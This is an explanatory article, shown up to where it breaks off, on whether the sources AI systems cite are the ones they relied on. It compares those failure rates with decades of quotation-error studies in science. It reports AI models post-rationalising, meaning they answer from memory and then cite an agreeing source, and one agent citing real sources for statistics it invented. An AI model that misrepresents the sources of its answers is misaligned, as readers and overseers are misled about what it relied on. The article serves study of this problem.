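# Checking whether the sources an AI cites are the ones it relied on

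## The two claims a citation makes

AI systems often cite sources in their answers with a bracketed number, a link or a title. A reader usually assumes that the source supports the statement and that the system got the statement from it. The second assumption is why Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, call the citation marker "a promise about provenance". Readers tend to make the same two assumptions about the references in scientific articles, and researchers have spent decades checking published articles against their references, mostly to see whether the sources support the statements.

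One claim can be true when the other is false, even in very simple cases. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Germany and supplies a passage that reads "The capital of Germany is Berlin". The model answers "Berlin" and cites the passage. It would have given the same answer without the passage, because its training text repeats the fact many times. The passage contains the answer, but the model may not have used it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to separate two properties that earlier work had often treated as one.

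The first property is support, which means the source contains what a reader needs to back the statement. The second is reliance, which means the source causally influenced the statement. If the source had been absent or its content had been different, the statement or its basis would have differed.

### Where an answer can come from

A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine those probabilities, until the model predicts a very large body of text well. This also stores a lot of factual knowledge in the weights. Researchers call this knowledge parametric memory, to distinguish it from information in the prompt.

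Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, adds a second supply of facts. A search component finds documents that match the question, and the model writes its answer with those documents in the prompt. This gives the model newer or more specialised material than its training text, and it gives the reader something to check. The model still uses its parametric memory, because each next-token probability depends on both the prompt and the weights. The resulting words are not labelled by origin. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is named after the problem that a match between an answer and a retrieved passage does not show that the passage caused the answer.

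Systems also differ in when they add citations. Some write an answer, then search for a document to cite. Others retrieve documents, write an uncited answer, and run an independent search for sources to attach. Wallat and colleagues regard citations from both designs as unfaithful by construction, since they do not reflect how the model arrived at the answer. A model that writes its citations along with the answer may be naming the documents it used, but the design does not guarantee it.

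### What makes a citation faithful

Wallat and colleagues give a definition with three conditions. Let $A$ be the set of documents that the system retrieved and put in the model's context, $s$ a statement in the answer, and $a$ the document that the model cites for it. The citation is faithful if:

1. $a$ is in $A$;
2. $a$ supports $s$;
3. $a$ had a causal effect on $s$.

Others have adopted the definition. *Advancing ESG Intelligence* (2026), which presents an AI agent for sustainable finance, calls its conditions existence, support and causality.

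The existence condition excludes invented references. It also means that a model can never faithfully cite a training document, however much that document shaped the answer. On this view, a model that answers from parametric memory should either cite itself or cite nothing.

Support can be hard to check because a citation may cover only a single word. In one example, the model attaches a citation to "tallest" in an answer about penguins. That word can't be checked against a passage on its own, so a reader has to check the underlying claim, that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world. The published version of *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) therefore applies the second and third conditions to the underlying claim. A test on the word alone would pass any passage that contains it.

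Causality is the hard one. Wallat and colleagues derive a more concrete requirement from it. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, either the statement should change or the model should reach it from another source, such as a different document or its own memory. The second possibility complicates the Berlin case. If someone removes the passage and the model still says "Berlin", it may have ignored the passage the first time, but it may equally have taken the answer from the passage then and from memory now.

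Changing a passage's content reveals more than removing the passage. Yu and colleagues describe a model that answers "Paris" with or without a passage naming Paris. When the passage is replaced with one that names Rome, an answer of "Rome" means the model followed the passage, and "Paris" means it followed memory. They caution that this test shows what the model does when passage and memory conflict, but not where the original answer came from when the two agreed.

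*How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) argues that faithfulness "is not observable from input-output behavior alone" and that an auditor has to examine the computation inside the model. This is plainly right for a single answer, since a model can produce the same words and the same citation whether or not it relied on the source. But the claim seems too strong when an auditor deliberately alters the inputs and compares the answers. Such comparisons are ordinary causal evidence, even if they leave cases like Berlin open.

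Many authors use "faithful" to mean only that the cited text supports the claim. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026), for instance, measures "claim-citation faithfulness" by how well the cited text supports the claim. A system that scores high on such a measure may still have answered everything from memory.

### The four combinations

Support and reliance can each be present or absent, which gives four kinds of citation.

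Readers assume that a cited document both supports the answer and is the source the model relied on. This is true when, for example, the model takes "Berlin" from the document that states it and cites that document. The clearest cases involve facts that the model cannot have in its parametric memory, such as a figure from a report published after its training ended.

It is harder to notice when a cited document supports the answer but the model didn't rely on it, because a reader who opens the document will find that it confirms the answer. Van Dort and Heuss imagine a medical system that answers a question about drug interactions from its training and then cites a document that happens to agree. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. The model answers first and then finds a passage that agrees, perhaps just by matching words. Their experiment, which altered the retrieved documents,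 led them to think this is common.

A passage can also cause a statement without supporting it. In *ContextCite*, a method for tracing a model's response to parts of its prompt, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) consider a model that misreads a passage and writes something false. A reader who checks the citation may conclude that the model made the statement up, when it actually misread the passage. In a milder case, the model makes no error. A passage saying only that Bonn is no longer the capital might help a model towards "Berlin" without containing the answer.

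Khan and Bhuyan give an example of a citation with neither property. They asked a model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It correctly answered Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then copied four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", onto the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt. The summary does not say who played the Joker in the film, and the model had given its answer before the four words were added. The added words changed which source the model cited, but only influence on the statement itself counts as reliance.

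All four combinations start from a source that the model cited, but a source can also shape an answer without being cited. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) looks for this by removing each retrieved document in turn and regenerating the answer. When asked whether the film-makers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, the model cited exactly the two documents that the benchmark lists as the right evidence. One of the two registered as weakly influential when removed, while seven uncited documents registered as influential. That count deserves some scepticism, because the measure responds to any change in wording and the cut-off for each question is set at or above the median score. The method therefore ranks the documents for that question more than it establishes that seven of them mattered. But a reader who checks only the cited sources cannot find such influence, however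 much of it there is.

### Corroborative and contributive attribution

Two research communities had been studying the two properties separately, and both called their subject "attribution". In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) distinguished corroborative attribution, which identifies sources that support a statement, from contributive attribution, which identifies sources that produced it.

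A source corroborates a statement if it contains the statement word for word, states it in other words, or logically implies it. This depends only on the two texts, so the same sources would corroborate the statement if a different model had written it. Corroboration is therefore comparatively easy to check, because the checker needs only the statement and the source, not access to the system.

Whether a source contributed to an answer depends on the particular model and on what it would have output without the source. In their main definition, Worledge and colleagues consider only training documents and compare the model with one that never trained on the document in question. In their example, a model gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometres. If the model without the document would output "at least 3,000 kilometres", the document contributed, because the original answer does not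 follow from the new one. If it would output "3,475,000 metres", the document did not contribute in this sense, because only the units have changed. An appendix extends the definition to material in the prompt, comparing the model's answer with what it would have written without the source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues build their method on that version.

Some uses call for both corroboration and contribution. A lawyer who has a model draft a rental contract wants corroborating sources to show that the clauses comply with local law, and those sources may well be newer than the model. The lawyer may also want to know whether contracts written for another state or country contributed to the wording.

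### Putting numbers on support and reliance

To check support, people or another model compare the statement with the source and judge whether the source supports it. Two readers will agree on some verdicts by luck, so studies often report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For example, if two raters each approve nine citations in ten at random, they will agree on about 82% of the citations, but their kappa will be about zero.

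For reliance, the usual quantity is an attribution score, a number for how much a source influenced an output. Researchers compute such scores from a model's probabilities, its gradients (how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input) or its internal activations. The simplest kind compares the probability of the response $R$ to a question $Q$ with the full context $C$ and with one source $s_i$ left out:

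$$\text{score}(s_i) = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus s_i, Q)$$

A large score means that the response becomes much less likely when the source is removed. In the Berlin case, the score would be close to zero whether or not the model had read the passage, because the model can give the same answer from memory. Scores can also be close to zero when two passages state the same fact, because the model can still use one when the other is removed.

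To test whether a score identifies the right sources, researchers try it on cases where they already know the answer. They often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a random source the model used scores higher than a random source it didn't use, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance. The AUROC measures how well a score ranks sources, but it does not provide a threshold for separating "used" from "not used".

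### Why an overseer needs both

If a cited source supports a statement, a reader can verify the statement without trusting the model. For someone who wants a single fact and has time to open the source, that may be enough, wherever the model got the fact. When AI agents write whole reports, finding time to check every source is difficult. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that human oversight of research agents can scale only if checking a claim takes less effort than redoing the work, and proposes that agents keep a record linking each claim to its sources through the reasoning in between. Such a record saves effort only if it shows the sources and reasoning the agent actually relied on.

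An overseer also has to predict what the system will do next, and knowing that a source supports an answer helps little with that. Suppose a hospital corrects a document on drug interactions in the collection its assistant searches. If the assistant relied on the old document, the correction should change its answers. If it answered from parametric memory and cited the document afterwards, it may keep giving the old advice with a citation attached. The opposite risk is that someone slips a false document into the collection, which is more dangerous the more the model relies on what it retrieves. In both cases, the overseer needs to know which source would change the answer if it were altered.

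Post-rationalisation also makes a supported citation weaker evidence. A model that settles on an answer and then looks for a matching passage will tend to find one if one exists, and it may leave out passages that disagree. An overseer who confirms every citation in such a report learns that some support was available, but not whether the model considered the evidence against its answer.

Checking citations can also help an overseer decide how far to trust a model's other reports about itself. Wallat and colleagues treat citations as a form of self-explanation, like the reasoning steps many models write before answering. An outsider can test a citation by changing the source, but most of what an agent reports about itself, such as why it chose one approach over another, is harder to test. If a model's stated sources regularly differ from the ones that influenced it, an overseer has grounds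 to discount those other reports too, at least until someone checks them. Such differences can arise without any intent to deceive. In the one model that van Dort and Heuss examined, the decision to cite seemed to depend heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the question and the document.

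## How often scientists' citations fail to support the claim

Researchers have been checking scientific articles against their references since the 1980s. When a source fails to support the statement that cites it, they call this a quotation error, to distinguish it from a misspelt name or wrong page number in the reference list. A "quotation" here is any statement with a reference, whether or not it repeats the source's words.

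Most of the studies cover medicine. The latest pooled estimate for that field is that about one quotation in six is wrong (Baethge and Jergas, 2025, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*). Results vary greatly between studies, partly because researchers differ in which citations they check, what they count as an error and who they choose to judge.

### How researchers check quotations

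The researchers first choose journals, usually well-known ones in their own specialty, because only an orthopaedic surgeon, for example, can judge many of the citations in orthopaedics. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, examined 15 medical studies and found only one that used randomly chosen journals.

The researchers draw a random sample of references, typically one or two hundred, from the articles in those journals. They then try to fetch each cited work, and normally drop the reference if they can't find it. In a study of burns journals, for example, the researchers dropped four of 117 references for this reason.

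Next they find where the article cites the work and compare the claim with the source. Ideally two people do this independently, but Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, found evidence of a second independent rater in only 15 of 28 studies. The raters also grade each error. An error is major if the claim misrepresents the source or has no support in it, and minor if the claim still holds. One of the first such studies, by De Lacey and colleagues in 1985, describes an article that made a firm statement about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited a source that never mentions the syndrome, which is a major error. Another article referred to 42 patients when the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients, which is a minor error.

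Raters have to decide how literally to read a sentence. Suppose an article says psychiatrists have long debated some question and cites three papers. Read literally, the sentence needs a source about the history of the debate. In an earlier study, Baethge accepted such citations if the papers were examples of the debate, and Jergas and Baethge think most other researchers were equally lenient.

Researchers who check citations also need a rule for references that an article cites several times. Mogull looked at ten studies that reported errors per reference. In four of them, the researchers recorded the most serious error for each reference, in one the least serious, and in one whatever they found at the first mention. The researchers in the other four did not explain their rule. A team that records the worst error will report more errors, and more major ones, than a team that looks only at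 the first mention, even if both read the same articles.

Finally, the raters compare their verdicts and discuss disagreements until they reach a consensus. Seven of the 46 studies that Baethge and Jergas pooled gave a figure for how well the raters had agreed. The average Cohen's kappa was 0.73 (range 0.61 to 0.96), which is good agreement by the usual convention.

A kappa of 0.73 still leaves a fair amount of disagreement about which quotations are wrong. Suppose two raters each mark 17 quotations in 100 as errors. They would agree on about 72 of the 100 by chance alone, and with a kappa of 0.73 they agree on about 92. They then share 13 errors, and each marks about four more that the other accepts, which is nearly a quarter of the errors each one marks. Minor errors are probably the main source of disagreement. Only one of the studies in the 2015 review reported agreement separately by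 grade of error, and its kappa for minor errors was 0.26.

### The estimate for medicine

Baethge and Jergas carried out a meta-analysis, statistically pooling 46 studies published between 1985 and 2024. The studies came from 14 countries and covered 22 medical fields. Together they included 32,074 quotations, although Baethge and Jergas had to estimate some of the counts.

The estimated total error rate was 16.9% (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%). Major errors made up 8.0% of quotations (6.4% to 10.0%) and minor errors 7.8% (5.7% to 10.5%). Secondary citations, where an article cites a work that only repeats someone else's finding, made up 5.3% (3.3% to 8.5%). These three rates add up to more than the total because they come from different sets of studies. All 46 studies reported a total, but 36 reported major and minor errors and only 18 reported secondary citations.

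A wrong quotation doesn't necessarily damage the article that contains it. In a 2020 study, Baethge rated how much each wrong quotation mattered to the message of its paper. About 21% were of high importance, 74% intermediate and 5% negligible. There is little other evidence on the consequences of wrong quotations.

The authors also regressed the error rate (as log-odds) on the year and found no trend. The slope was −0.002 per year, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.02. They conclude that quotation accuracy has not improved in forty years. The best estimate is almost exactly flat, but small yearly changes add up, so the interval allows for large changes over that period. At one end, the odds of an error would have fallen by about two thirds since the mid-1980s, and at the other they would have roughly doubled. It would be safer to say that nobody has detected an improvement, despite decades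 of articles urging authors to check their references.

Prestige offers little protection. Journals with higher impact factors had somewhat lower error rates, but the correlation was weak (−0.25).

### Errors per reference and errors per quotation

In their 2015 meta-analysis, the same two authors had estimated a total error rate of 25.4%. Almost all of the drop between the two papers comes from a change in the denominator, so it is little evidence that medical authors have become more careful.

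An article often cites the same reference more than once. Baethge and Jergas found 14 studies that counted both references and quotations, with an average of 1.56 quotations per reference. If an article has 50 references and 78 quotations, and 13 of the quotations are wrong, the error rate is 26% per reference but 17% per quotation. Most early researchers divided errors by references, and the 2015 estimate largely followed them. For the 2025 estimate, Baethge and Jergas divided by quotations. For the 22 of 46 studies that reported only the number of references, they multiplied that number by 1.56 to estimate the number of quotations. They recalculated the result for the original 28 studies in the same way and got 17.0%.

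Mogull made a similar correction in 2017. The 15 studies in that review contained 804 errors among 3,337 references, a ratio of 24.1%. Mogull objected to calling this a percentage, since an article can contain more wrong quotations than it has references. One team had found a single reference attached to 13 different statements. Assuming 1.66 quotations per reference, Mogull estimated that the 15 studies covered 5,535 quotations, which lowered the error rate to 14.5% (10.5% to 18.6%). About two thirds of the errors were major, or roughly 9% of all quotations, which is close to the 8.0% in the newer meta-analysis. Mogull's total is lower partly because it excludes secondary citations, which the review counted separately at 10.4%.

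The older figure, 25.4%, was the share of references in medical articles that contained an error. *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications* (Sarol, Ming and colleagues, 2024), a paper about detecting quotation errors automatically, misreports it as the share of articles that contain one. At a rate of 25.4% of references, an article with 50 references would contain about a dozen errors, and error-free articles would be rare.

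Dividing errors by quotations is right, but estimating the number of quotations may have made the rate too low. The error rate was 12.7% in the 22 studies where Baethge and Jergas had to estimate that number and 21.5% (16.8% to 27.0%) in the 24 where they didn't, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. They therefore consider their overall figure conservative. One likely cause is that some researchers checked only one quotation per reference. Multiplying their references by 1.56 then adds quotations that nobody checked and treats them all as correct. Researchers who count every quotation may also work more thoroughly and find more errors. Under either explanation, 21.5% is the figure to use for an estimate without imputed counts, and the true rate may be nearer to one in five than the widely quoted "one in six".

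### Why the average is a poor benchmark

The narrow interval around 16.9% describes only the uncertainty about the average of many studies, not how much one set of articles differs from another. It can still make the figure look ideal to people who audit AI systems, who often want a human error rate for comparison.

Baethge and Jergas give a 95% prediction interval of 5% to 46%, the range in which the true error rate of a new, similar study would probably fall. For major errors alone, the interval is 2% to 26%.

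Their published figures show where the width comes from. They worked in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, in which the average of 16.9% is −1.59. They estimated the variance of the true rates between studies at 0.493. The standard error of the average, which follows from the confidence interval, is about 0.107. With a multiplier of 2.02 for 95% coverage, the prediction interval is

$$-1.59 \pm 2.02\sqrt{0.493 + 0.107^2} \approx -1.59 \pm 1.43$$

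Converted back into percentages, −3.02 and −0.16 are about 5% and 46%. Nearly all of the prediction interval's width comes from the differences between studies (0.493). More studies would shrink the 0.107 and narrow the confidence interval, but the prediction interval would stay almost as wide.

Comparing an AI system's citation errors fairly with those of human authors requires a sample of human articles from the same field, checked by the same raters under the same rules. If an auditor finds that 12% of a system's citations fail to support their statements, that is below the average of 16.9% for medical researchers. But a rate of 6% or 30% would not be unusual if the same auditor applied the same rules to human-written articles in the system's field. Jergas and Baethge warned in 2015 that their averages describe only the general size of the problem. The rates in the studies they pooled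 ranged from 6.7% to 83%.

It is less clear whether the spread reflects real differences between articles or differences between raters. Jergas and Baethge lean towards real differences, at least for major errors, and Mogull describes a case that supports this view. Two teams sampled orthopaedic journals within about two years of each other, using very similar methods. By Mogull's recalculation, one found errors in 34.2% of quotations and the other in 17.9%. But they nearly agreed on the two journals that appeared in both samples, with 22.8% against 20.0% for one journal and 15.8% against 16.2% for the other. If the first team had been stricter, it should have found more errors in the shared journals too. More likely, the other journals in its sample had higher error rates.

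### Other fields and other definitions

Outside medicine there are fewer studies, and their definitions of an error often differ. Smith and Cumberledge (2020), in *Quotation Errors in General Science Journals*, checked 250 randomly chosen citations and found an error rate of 25%. The citations came from *Nature*, *Science*, *Nature Communications*, *Science Advances* and *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, so the finding attracted attention as evidence that even the most prestigious journals get a quarter of their citations wrong.

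According to Times Higher Education, the 25% consists of 8.5% of citations that were unsubstantiated, 3.6% that were partially unsubstantiated, and 12.9% that were attached to statements no outside source could have substantiated. For example, authors might cite a paper whose methods they say they followed. A reader can look up the methods but can't tell whether the authors changed a step. This is a reasonable complaint about scientific writing, but it differs from misrepresenting a source. Without that category the rate would be about 12%, below the medical average. The sample is also small, so sampling error alone gives the 25% a margin of about five percentage points either way.

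For history, *Selected Citations from American Historical Review, Economic History Review, Isis* (Cumberledge, Smith and Riley, 2021) records whether each source supported its proposition fully, partially or not at all. The error rate across five journals was about 24%. In 2015, Jergas and Baethge had suspected that misleading citations might be harder to get away with in the humanities, where authors often use footnotes to explain what a source contributes, but they knew of no study that had tested this. The history result does not support their idea, although different people did the judging.

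Cobb, Crumly and colleagues (2024), in *The problem of miscitation in psychological science*, compared 3,347 claims in eight leading psychology journals with the findings they cited. They judged that 9.5% completely mischaracterised the findings and another 9.3% left out important nuances. *Why citation accuracy matters in psychological science* (2025) reports that Marcus and colleagues applied similar categories to the briefs that the American Psychological Association submits to courts, and found that 7% of citations completely misrepresented the research and another 20% omitted key qualifiers. The rates of outright misrepresentation are similar, but the rate of missing nuance is about twice as high in the briefs. The briefs may contain more omissions because they are meant to inform a decision in few words. The difference could also come from the raters, who have the most room to disagree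 about nuance, as the low kappa for minor errors suggests.

Sarol and colleagues found errors in 39.2% of 3,063 citations, more than twice the medical average, although they too studied biomedical papers. Several of their choices help explain the difference. They started from 100 highly cited articles and favoured later papers that cited the same article repeatedly. They wanted labelled data to train error-detection software, so they didn't particularly need a representative sample. They counted secondary citations to any kind of article as errors, while earlier researchers had mostly applied that category to reviews. They also added a category for citations where the reader can't tell what the source is meant to contribute, which often happens when a sentence ends with four or five references. The raters were life-science students who double-checked one another's work but were not specialists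 in each topic.

*Cognitive biases and research miscitations* (2025), a systematic review of more than 1,400 papers, reports an even higher miscitation rate of 44.8%. It also proposes that authors can miscite unintentionally because of ordinary memory failures. They may confuse two sources, remember only the gist of a finding, or come to believe a claim because they have seen it repeated.

### Asking the authors of the cited work

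A paper's authors usually know its contents best, and they are the most likely to notice when a citation leaves out a qualification. They also have a reason to be generous, because citations help their careers. Two teams have asked authors to judge citations of their own papers.

Pavlovic and colleagues (2021) examined 7,438 citations to 27 highly cited biomedical articles that members of their own team had written. According to Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield (2025), in *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?*, three team members reviewed the citations first and consulted the first author of the cited article when they suspected an error. The final error rate was 9.2%, one of the lowest in this literature. The procedure may have helped to keep it low, because first authors could clear citations that the reviewers doubted but were not consulted about those the reviewers accepted.

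Wakeling and colleagues ran a much broader survey. They collected citations from open-access journals, removed self-citations, and emailed 127,928 corresponding authors. They showed each author one citation of their article, in its original paragraph, and asked questions about it. About 2% (2,648) replied. The researchers attributed the low response rate mainly to spam filters, which would bias the result little. But the measured error rate would be too high if irritated authors were more likely to reply, and too low if flattered ones were.

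In a survey by Wakeling and colleagues, 16.6% of cited authors disagreed that the citation of their article was appropriate. The researchers treat this as their error rate, and it almost exactly matches the medical average, but the match depends on which survey question is used. Asked how far their article supported the statement, 62.4% of the cited authors said fully, 29.5% said partially, 6.5% said it was unrelated, and 1.6% said it contradicted the statement. If only unrelated and contradictory citations count as errors, the rate is 8.1%. If anything short of full support counts, it is 37.6%. These rates span most of the range in the literature, even though they come from the same people judging the same citations.

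The cited authors often accepted imprecise citations. Of those who thought that the citation oversimplified their work, 43.7% still called it appropriate. One wrote that the statement lacked nuance but was "good enough". They approved of 83.2% of citations that drew on a central element of their article, but only 38.7% of those that drew on its background material.

Error rates by discipline ranged from 13.1% in the physical and environmental sciences to 20.4% in engineering, but the differences were not statistically significant. Wakeling and colleagues infer from this that earlier studies' results varied mostly because researchers applied different standards. Their survey does show how much the standard matters. But some of the groups were small (only 98 respondents were in engineering), and comparing disciplines can't rule out large differences between journals within a discipline, which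 the two orthopaedic studies seem to show. Different standards and real differences between journals probably each explain part of the variation.

The survey also excluded self-citations, which may push the rate up. Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens (2025), in *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation*, found that authors report their own earlier work more faithfully than other people's. They used software instead of human judges to compare about 13 million citing sentences with the papers cited. For each citing sentence, a trained model picked the closest match among the cited paper's sentences that state results or conclusions, then scored the similarity of the two claims from 1 to 5. Most scores were around 3.5.

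Chen and colleagues had enough pairs to detect patterns that a sample of 200 would miss. Fidelity was also higher when the cited paper was recent, free to read or in the same field. Their scores can't be turned into an error rate, because a score of 3.5 might be given to a fair summary in different words or to a claim that has lost an essential condition. Using the best match for each citation can also overstate fidelity, since the author may have had another sentence in mind.

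### What the error rates leave out

All these studies check existing citations, so they can't detect missing ones. An article may state a finding without any source, or cite two studies that agree with it and ignore three that don't. Baethge and Jergas note that none of their 46 studies measured missing citations. Several authors who answered Wakeling and colleagues considered missing citations the more serious problem, and complained of articles that claimed a discovery without citing earlier work that had already made it.

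Error counts can also miss invented references, because researchers normally drop a reference from both the errors and the total when they can't trace its source. This mattered little when untraceable references were mostly typing mistakes, but authors now use language models, which can produce plausible references to studies that don't exist. In *Fabricated citations*, Topaz, Roguin and colleagues (2026) audited 2.5 million biomedical papers for invented references. Baethge and Jergas, whose newest quotations date from 2022, suggest that their estimate may be among the last largely unaffected by AI.

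The error rates are also very weak evidence of whether authors used the sources they cite. An author who studied a paper closely but misunderstood one result adds one error to the count, and so does an author who never opened it. A late revision can also cause an error by leaving a reference attached to the wrong sentence. Even an accurate quotation doesn't show that the author read the source, because the author may have copied the statement and its reference from someone else's article. Raters who compare the statement with the source will still mark it as correct.

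## How often AI citations fail to support the claim

The researchers who checked medical articles read each source themselves. Researchers who study AI answers usually have another model check the citations, because an AI system can write thousands of them in a day. The share that fails ranges from about 6% to well over half, depending on the system and the rules of the check. These rates cannot be compared directly with the 16.9% for medical authors, because the studies count different things and apply different standards.

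### The automated check

A program splits the answer into statements, usually sentences, and pairs each one with the text of the source cited for it. A model then checks whether the source supports the statement. Some researchers use an entailment model, which is trained to predict whether one text implies another, while others give written instructions to a general language model. Both methods only compare the two texts, so they don't test whether the AI relied on the source to write the statement.

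Each step needs rules for awkward cases. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) apply a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) instead use a model to match citations to sentences, and discard sentences that need no citation. They also check each statement against the text the system retrieved at the time. Onweller and colleagues download each page again, so they sometimes hit a paywall or find that the page has changed.

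### Citation precision and recall

Researchers usually report two numbers:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{citations that support their statement}}{\text{all citations}}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{statements that their cited sources support}}{\text{all statements that need a citation}}$$

Suppose a model describes a new tram line in four sentences:

1. It gives the opening date and cites a news article that confirms it.
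2. It gives the length of the line and the number of stops. It cites a map, which shows only the length, and a timetable, which shows only the stops.
3. It says that passenger numbers have doubled and cites the operator's website, which has no passenger numbers.
4. It gives the cost and cites nothing.

*DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) accepts a citation if the source supports at least one claim in the sentence. By that rule, three of the four citations pass, so precision is 75%. Recall is 50% because the cited sources fully support only the first two sentences.

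Small changes to the rules can greatly change both precision and recall. If each source must support the whole sentence alone, the map and the timetable fail and precision drops to 25%. Onweller and colleagues judge each source separately, so their method may well reject citations of this kind. For recall, Patel and colleagues also accept sources cited in a neighbouring sentence. Under this rule, if the operator's website gives the cost of the line, sentence 4 passes and recall rises to 75%.

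*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) points out that an uncited sentence lowers recall but doesn't affect precision. Uncited sentences don't affect the human error rates either, because the researchers checked only the citations that authors had made. The nearest AI equivalent of the 16.9% is therefore 100% minus precision.

### Errors by the judge

The model that checks the citations also makes mistakes. For *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers checked 80 claims from AI-written reports. They agreed with the model 69% of the time on whether the cited sources fully supported a claim. In 85% of the disagreements, the model had accepted a claim that the researchers rejected. The model was too lenient on about 26% of all claims and too strict on about 5%, so its support rate was about 22 percentage points higher than theirs. Excluding one system whose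 claims were hard to interpret raised agreement to 75%.

*Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which tests how well models back up clinical claims with verbatim quotes, reports the opposite bias in its model judge. Two annotators labelled 70 pairs of claims and quotes as fully supported, partially supported or neither. Their agreement with the judge (kappas of 0.86 and 0.81) was about the same as their agreement with each other (0.85), but whenever an annotator and the judge disagreed, the judge's label was harsher. A short quote is probably easier to judge than a long web page, which may explain the better agreement. Because the direction of the bias varies between studies, readers can't correct a published rate by assuming that model judges are always too generous.

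### Deep-research agents

Deep-research agents run many web searches and write a long report with citations. Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models in this role on 130 research questions. They checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the specific facts in the statement that cited it. A language model did the last two checks, and the researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand to calibrate the fact check.

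For each of the 11 proprietary models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant. But the share of citations that passed the fact check ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. The lowest score among the three open models was 24%. A working link to a relevant page is therefore weak evidence that the page supports the statement.

Under the strict rule used for these scores, a citation failed if the source contradicted the facts, did not contain them, or left the judge uncertain. A patient human reader might therefore have accepted some of the citations that failed.

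Onweller and colleagues also varied the limit on searches and other tool calls for two of the models. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of citations that passed fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They attribute the drop to information overload, since a model with many sources can more easily mix them up. That is plausible, but a model that searches more may also write more ambitious reports with claims that are harder to support. The experiment did not hold the claims constant, so it can't separate the two explanations.

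Hirsch and colleagues studied three open-source agents, using GPT-5 mini as the judge. On 20 research tasks, recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes instead of the web pages they were based on, so a reader had nothing to check. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, often cited a real source for a statistic it had invented.

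They also measured precision for AI-Q, this time on 50 tasks. Precision was 87.6%, and recall on the same tasks was 64.5%. About one citation in eight failed to support its claim, and more than a third of the statements that needed support lacked it. AI-Q therefore looks better if only its precision is reported.

The rate also depends on how developers set up the agent. In AI-Q, one agent writes the final report from notes by other agents. When Hirsch and colleagues replaced those notes with extracts from the sources, precision rose to 94.1%, halving the share of citations that failed. Each figure has a standard error of two to three points, so the true gain could be much smaller.

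### AI search and news assistants

In 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang found that citations fully supported only about half of the sentences written by the generative search engines of the time. Search products have changed a lot since then, but unsupported statements remain common.

*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes a test of the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. Oumi, a start-up, ran the test at the request of the New York Times, using SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with known answers. It used its own model to check whether the cited sources supported each claim, and it sells tools for building such models. Of 1,609 summaries written by Gemini 3, 91% gave the correct answer. The cited sources supported 67% of the 4,876 claims in those summaries, but only 39% of the summaries were both correct and fully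 supported.

The last two figures come from the same verdicts. A summary contained about three claims on average, and a single unsupported claim failed it. If claims failed independently, about 30% of summaries would have no unsupported claims ($0.67^3 \approx 0.30$). The actual share was higher because unsupported claims tended to occur in the same summaries.

Oumi compared each claim only with the passages that Google's links highlight, so a claim failed if its support was elsewhere on the page, even though a reader who opened the link could have found it. Google objected that SimpleQA doesn't represent what people search for. Webb checked the judge by hand on a sample of only 25 accurate summaries.

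Oumi ran 158 questions with both Gemini 2 and Gemini 3. Gemini 3 was correct more often (94% against 89%), but the share of summaries that were correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. The share with a correct answer and at least one unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%. These two figures are shares of all 158 summaries, although The Decoder reported them as shares of the correct answers. As shares of the correct answers, they would be about 42% and 60%.

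In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters rated 2,709 answers that the free versions of four assistants gave to news questions. They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. In one case, Gemini attributed its account of a gesture by Elon Musk to Radio France but linked to a video from *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information.

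The EBU figure covers more than failed citations, because an answer that gave no sources also counted as a sourcing problem. The broadcasters had asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' own material where possible, so the raters knew that material well but also had an interest in how the assistants treated it.

### Invented references in published papers

A reference to a work that doesn't exist can't support a claim. Researchers have counted such references in published papers, where they mostly reflect what human authors accept from AI tools.

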